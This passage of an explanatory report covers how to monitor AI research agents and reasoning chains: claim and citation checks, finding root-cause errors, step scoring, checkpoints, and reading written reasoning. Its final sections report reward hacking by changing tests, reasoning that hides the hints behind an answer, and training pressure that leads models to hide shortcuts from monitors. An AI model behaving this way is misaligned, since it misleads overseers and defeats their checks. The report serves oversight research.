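Such monitors can raise many flags. Hirsch and colleagues found that, of the sentences that needed citations, 58.7% had adequate ones in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in those of a third open-source system, TrajectoryKit. Flagging every failure would therefore mark between 41% and 93% of these sentences, depending on the system. The systems also failed in different ways. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the agent's internal notes instead of the original pages, an error that a program could often repair. About 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were statements that its inputs did not support. Sorting flags by remedy makes it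 easier to find unsupported statements among the repairable citations.

### What a claim check misses

A false claim can pass all of these steps, as 1872 would if the answer cited the obituary. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that checking citations can't reveal this.

To catch a false source, the monitor has to look beyond what the agent retrieved. The checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) runs its own web searches on the most important statements and marks each one right, wrong or unknown. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) has a judge model check the source itself by searching for independent support for its central claim. The judge is instructed not to call a claim false just because it is unfamiliar. A new search can still go wrong if many pages repeat the same mistake, so the monitor should count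 ten copies of the same obituary as one source.

Searching for new evidence is harder and more expensive than comparing a claim with a passage. On expert-level research claims, Huang and colleagues found that four older checkers, which mostly relied on search snippets, were right only 53% to 59% of the time. About six in ten of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been right about as often. Their own checker reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. With GPT-4.1, it was right 83% of the time at $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost of the report to $42 but lowered accuracy to 76%.

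Claim checks also don't detect what the report leaves out. If the agent never found the dictionary, checking the report's sentences won't show that a better source exists. If the user asked only for works performed in London and the agent listed every work, performed there or not, each item on the list may still be fully supported.

### Checking the search itself

Some of these omissions are visible in the trajectory. The easiest check is whether the agent opened its sources. A program can compare each cited URL with the agent's fetch calls and flag any page that the agent saw only as a snippet. A flag shows that the agent never saw the context of the claim, though the claim may still be correct.

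The monitor can also list every restriction in the user's request and look for a step that addressed each one. DeepHalluBench automates this by matching each action to the requirements it seems most relevant to. But an action can address a restriction without satisfying it. An agent that searches for "Varnholt London performances" and then lists a work performed only in Leeds would pass this check, so the monitor should also test each item in the answer against each restriction.

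A third check is whether the agent looked for conflicting evidence before it stopped. After finding 1872 in the obituary, did it make any search that could have turned up a different year? If it found a conflict, does the report mention it? Zhan and colleagues interpret agents' declining use of later evidence as a possible sign that they settle too early on what they found first. That possibility makes the check worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many errors the check would catch.

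Counting an agent's searches is a poor way to judge whether its answer is correct. Sánchez gave six leading agents 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with the full folder. With the full folder, the agents made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls, but their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the grading was lenient, and an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depend on that leniency.

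### From flags to human review

Suppose 20 of the 200 claims in a report are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 180 sound ones.

| | Unsupported | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |

A reviewer now has 27 claims to examine instead of 200. But a third of the flags are wrong, so automatically deleting every flagged claim would remove nine sound ones. It is better for the reviewer to check the flagged claims before deleting any.

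If the reviewer also checks 20 of the 173 unflagged claims at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two missed claims is only about 22%. That time is better spent checking the unflagged claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as a drug dose or the figure behind the main conclusion.

The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. If only four of the 200 claims were unsupported, the same checker would raise about 13 flags, of which fewer than four would be correct. As agents improve, reviewers will see more false alarms for each real error and may start dismissing flags without reading the evidence.

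Real checkers may do worse than this one. Judging by its scores, the best version of Huang and colleagues' checker, which uses GPT-5, catches roughly 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 8% of sound ones. On the same report, it would raise about 31 flags, only half of them correct, and miss four unsupported claims. It checks claims against the wider literature, which is harder than checking them against the pages an agent retrieved.

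Reviewers make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid 143 test claims among them, 120 of which contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors.

The specialists did much better when they had an agent's verdict and evidence to examine, reaching 90.9% accuracy after three rounds with increasingly capable agents. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same claims several times. But in the first of these rounds, the agent was wrong on 23 test claims that the specialists had originally judged correctly, and they kept the right answer on 19 of them, so they weren't simply deferring to the agent.

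## Monitoring long reasoning chains

A monitor can check the claims in a cited report one at a time and in any order, but in a reasoning chain, one mistake can make every later line wrong. In the savings problem, a wrong interest rate in the seventh year makes twenty-four balances wrong, although only one line needs correcting.

### Why the first wrong step matters

A monitor that checks only the final balance may detect an error but not locate it, so the agent has to redo all thirty years. It can also miss faulty reasoning, since models sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps. And by the end, the agent may have acted on its mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can often backtrack in mathematics but can't take back an email it has sent.

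The first step that looks wrong may only expose a mistake made earlier, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a travel-planning agent that recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate error in the food budget but left the hotel cost unchanged. Checking the addition would not have caught the hotel error, because the agent could add the wrong prices correctly.

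Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing with Insights* that capable agents may repair an early error before it affects the result. The most useful step to find is therefore the earliest one that introduced a serious error the agent never repaired. Zhang and colleagues define this step as the root cause of a failed run.

### Models that score each step

A process reward model is trained to score the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Developers use these models in training, but a monitor can also use them to look for errors.

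If a monitor scores each step on its own, it is unclear how it should score a correct eighth-year multiplication that starts from a wrong seventh-year balance. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the whole solution up to each step. An error in one part is also in every longer part, so the first part to fail ends at the first wrong step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5, so if the score is 0.96 after the sixth year and 0.31 after the seventh, the monitor flags the seventh.

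ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 mathematics solutions, is a common test of this ability. The model must name the first wrong step or conclude that the solution has none. If it finds the exact step in a share *a* of the faulty solutions and accepts a share *b* of the correct ones, its score is

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that finds 60% of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores 0.72, while one that accepts every solution scores zero. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes a second test, PRMBench, which takes an ordinary average of its results, so scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

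Training a good step scorer usually requires people to mark where solutions go wrong, which is slow. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* improved on a standard scorer trained in the same setup by 9.2%, but a model with much more step-level training data did best overall. Labels guessed by a program gave very poor results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer without step labels, using a language model's existing ability to judge solutions. Having the agent check itself takes the fewest resources, but *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists unreliable self-checking as a recurring failure.

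Agents that use tools are harder to score than mathematics solutions, because a reasonable search may find nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore had experts label each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. Their benchmark contains 1,000 runs and 8,509 labelled steps, and pairs of experts agreed on 89.1% of the labels before discussing them. The 20 language models they tested as judges labelled steps as helpful too often and had trouble distinguishing harmless exploration from error.

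In failed GAIA runs, 62.6% of the steps were labelled harmful. Fan and colleagues conclude from such figures that runs fail because mistakes accumulate, rather than because of a single mistake. But under their rules, every step that depends on an error also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the error, so one early mistake could produce the same percentage.

False alarms can spread in the same way. The checker in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) marks steps as suspect if they depend on a step it considers false. In one solution, it rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because it had retrieved a similar but different claim as evidence. It then flagged 18 steps in a row. A reviewer should start with the first flag in a block, since clearing it may clear the rest.

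### Finding the error in long runs

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs from coding, web and other tasks, with travel planning making up 60% of them. The runs average 156 steps. In the median run, the agent took another 48 steps after the root cause, and in 28.4% of runs it took more than 100. Zhang and colleagues tested six ways of finding the root cause, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

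| Method | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Read it step by step | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| FALAT, which traces dependencies between steps | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| ECHO, which combines several analyses by vote | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| RCTA, the researchers' own method | 24.1% | 37.4% |

RCTA summarises the run in segments, picks out suspicious steps and then rereads the original text of those steps. It also retrieves any instructions that one agent gave another, to see whether an agent made the error itself or followed a bad instruction. It still failed to identify the exact step where the error occurred in three-quarters of the runs.

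People find this task difficult too. When two annotators independently studied the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled the disagreements, but some of the "wrong" answers in the table may be defensible. A stronger model might also do better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Length seems to be part of the difficulty. On Who&When, an older collection whose runs average 22 steps, the five methods other than RCTA found the exact step 30% to 36% of the time. The two collections also contain different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) grouped runs within existing collections by length and found that the average accuracy of seven models fell as runs got longer. In 50 failed runs, its annotators found an average of 7.62 mistakes per run, only one of which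 was critical. A monitor can therefore point a reviewer to a real mistake that isn't the critical one.

Asking a model narrower questions may help it find the step where a run failed. Bi and colleagues turn a run into a graph of steps and have a model check specific conditions, such as whether an action fits the purpose stated just before it. Depending on the model, this method found the failing step in 25% to 78% of the Who&When runs by automatically generated agent teams and in 22% to 34% of those by hand-built teams.

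Long mathematical reasoning produces many flags as well. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of four models examine 1,920 attempts at problems from the AIME 2026 competition, averaging 154 steps each. The panel flagged about 3% of the steps, or 4.5 per attempt, and rated 42% of the flagged steps fatal to the solution. Long stretches of reasoning from a false premise were among the main fatal faults. The researchers did not compare the flags with human labels, so the counts may include many false alarms.

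Most of these results on agent runs also come from runs already known to have failed. Monitoring a run in progress is harder because the monitor must determine whether there is an error at all.

### Recomputing steps and comparing runs

For arithmetic, a program is a better checker than a language model. It can recalculate all thirty balances and report the first that differs from the agent's. It should take its inputs from the original table and the verified birth year, because a program that copies the agent's starting year will repeat the agent's mistake.

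An answer can sometimes be checked without redoing the work. In the problem about Aya's walk, the solution was a speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour and a 24-minute stop. At that speed, 9 kilometres take 3 hours and 36 minutes, and the stop brings the total to the required 4 hours. The faster walk also takes the stated 2 hours and 24 minutes. Substituting the answer into the original conditions would have exposed the model's incomplete restatement of the problem.

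A proof checker such as Lean does something similar for mathematics. A person or model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. A verified proof is much stronger evidence than a judge model's approval, but the formal theorem may not match the user's question. Recomputation has the same limit. In the three-bank problem, a program can confirm every balance along the agent's route without showing that no better route exists.

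When no program can do the check, a monitor can compare intermediate results from separate runs. If two runs agree on the balance for the first six years and disagree in the seventh, a reviewer needs to check only one multiplication. A vote on the final answers would show that the runs disagree but not where.

In a calculation where each total depends on the last, a difference usually persists once it appears. The monitor can therefore find the first difference by comparing the middle totals, then the middle totals of the half that contains it, and so on. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 steps. Halving worked badly in the LongRCA tests because a model had to judge which half contained the error, whereas here the monitor only has to check whether two numbers match.

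Comparing intermediate results only works if the runs use comparable steps. One agent may solve the three-bank problem forwards from the first year and another backwards from the last, so their intermediate numbers won't match even if both are right. Agreement is also weak evidence when both runs share a misconception, such as the same wrong birth year.

### Checkpoints and clean restarts

With checkpoints, an agent whose work fails a check can go back to the last saved state that passed instead of the beginning.

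Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.999. Without checks, the chance of a correct run is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Now divide the task into ten segments of 100 steps. The chance that a segment is correct is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so 9.5% of attempts contain an error. If a check catches 90% of these, about 0.95% of all attempts are faulty but pass anyway. When the agent redoes rejected segments until they pass, the share of accepted segments that are correct is

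0.905 / (0.905 + 0.0095) ≈ 0.990

All ten must be correct, which happens with probability 0.990^10, or about 90%. The agent does about 1,094 steps on average, including the repeated ones. The same calculation for other schedules gives:

| When the check happens | Correct runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 1,000 |
| Once, at the end | 85% | about 2,320 |
| Every 100 steps | 90% | about 1,094 |
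| Every 10 steps | 90% | about 1,009 |

A check at the end helps a lot if the agent can start again, but it more than doubles the work. Checking every 10 steps instead of every 100 barely changes the success rate, because the check still misses the same share of errors. The share of faulty segments it catches matters more. Catching 99% would raise the success rate to 99%, while catching only half would lower it to 60%. Catching 90% is realistic when a program recomputes the results, but may be optimistic for a judge model.

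The example assumes that every step is equally reliable, that the agent never repairs its own errors within a segment, and that it can undo a rejected segment completely. It also assumes no false alarms. If the check rejected 5% of correct segments at random, the success rate would hardly change, but the agent would do about 5% more work. A check that always rejected a particular correct segment would be worse, because the agent could never continue to the next segment.

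The most important assumption is that a retry fails independently of the previous attempt. If every retry repeats the original error, checking can't raise the success rate above 37%, because the faulty segment either keeps failing the check or eventually passes when a check misses the error. In a less extreme case, the agent gets a single hard step wrong 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. Checks every 100 steps then raise the success rate from 11% to about 72%. A limit on retries, after which a person or a different model takes over, keeps the agent from repeating the same mistake until a check misses it.

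Retries are more independent when each starts with a clean context. If the failed attempt stays in the agent's input, self-conditioning can make another error more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history reduces this effect.

The checkpoint must still contain everything the next segment needs. In the three-bank problem, that means the year, the best balance at each bank and the route that led to it. If the agent saves only the largest balance, it may lose the route that would have produced the highest final balance. Pai and Xian's MD5 runs needed the model's earlier reasoning as well as the numbers. A checkpoint can also preserve a false belief. If the agent that renamed its own account had restarted from a note that Alex had received the question, it would have gone on waiting with a clean context. The check should therefore compare the saved state with external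 evidence, such as the list of messages Alex received, before anyone treats it as correct.

### What written reasoning can show

The text that a reasoning model writes before it answers can reveal errors that don't appear in the answer. In the problem about Aya, it showed the line where the model lost the 4 hours. It can also reveal reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that its program is supposed to pass. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often stated such plans in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second model could catch many of them by reading it.

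A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

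Despite these percentages, the rest of the reasoning may have had value. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the steps don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. A reviewer who reads such an explanation may still be unable to tell that there was a hint.

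Giving a monitor an agent's written reasoning can make it miss more violations. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. According to Exame, OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the decline, and other studies found cases where reading the reasoning helped. Plausible justifications may have made bad actions look acceptable. A cautious monitor could judge the actions first, then use the reasoning to add flags but not remove them.

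### When training changes what the model writes

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and could put direct pressure on it. Hacking-related terms, used to measure how openly the model discussed shortcuts, appeared 61% less often. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

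Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. If these features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have shown an improvement even though shortcuts had become more common.

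In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the direct pressure made the model mention them less, though the effect could differ in size in larger models. OpenAI reported a similar result in 2025, when penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent without stopping most of the misbehaviour. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

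Newer models take fewer shortcuts, at least in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios from the security startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 took them 4.1% of the time. Even low rates add up over long tasks. An agent with 100 similar opportunities and an independent 0.8% chance of taking each would have a 55% chance of taking at least one shortcut. A monitor can't rely on the model to mention its shortcuts, so it should also check the work directly, for example by running the original tests on the finished program.

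### When a task requires written reasoning

Written reasoning is better evidence when the model can't do the task without it. In the running-sum tests, large models that had to answer directly failed after a few words, while thinking models managed far longer lists. On such a task, the text probably contains much of the work. Thezvi's account of Google's tests also suggests that hard tasks depend on written reasoning, since Argon did worse on them when it kept relevant reasoning out of the text. A model that has received a hint doesn't need written steps to repeat it, so it can leave the hint out of the text without doing worse. Recall is closer to the hint case, because filler text helped Gemini 2.5 Flash almost as much as real reasoning did.

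Even on a hard problem, not every line of a model's written reasoning is trustworthy, because the model may use only some of it. Chapra and colleagues found correct answers after wrong written steps, even on tasks that required many updates.

A monitor can test whether a line matters by changing it and letting the model continue. If someone adds £10 to the tenth balance in the savings problem and the final answer doesn't change, the model was not relying on that line. When Serval altered one of the record numbers, the model carried on from the altered number, so it was using the written count to produce the next one. Wrong earlier totals did not affect the Qwen3 thinking models on the running sum, however, so checking those totals would have shown little about how the models reached the next one.
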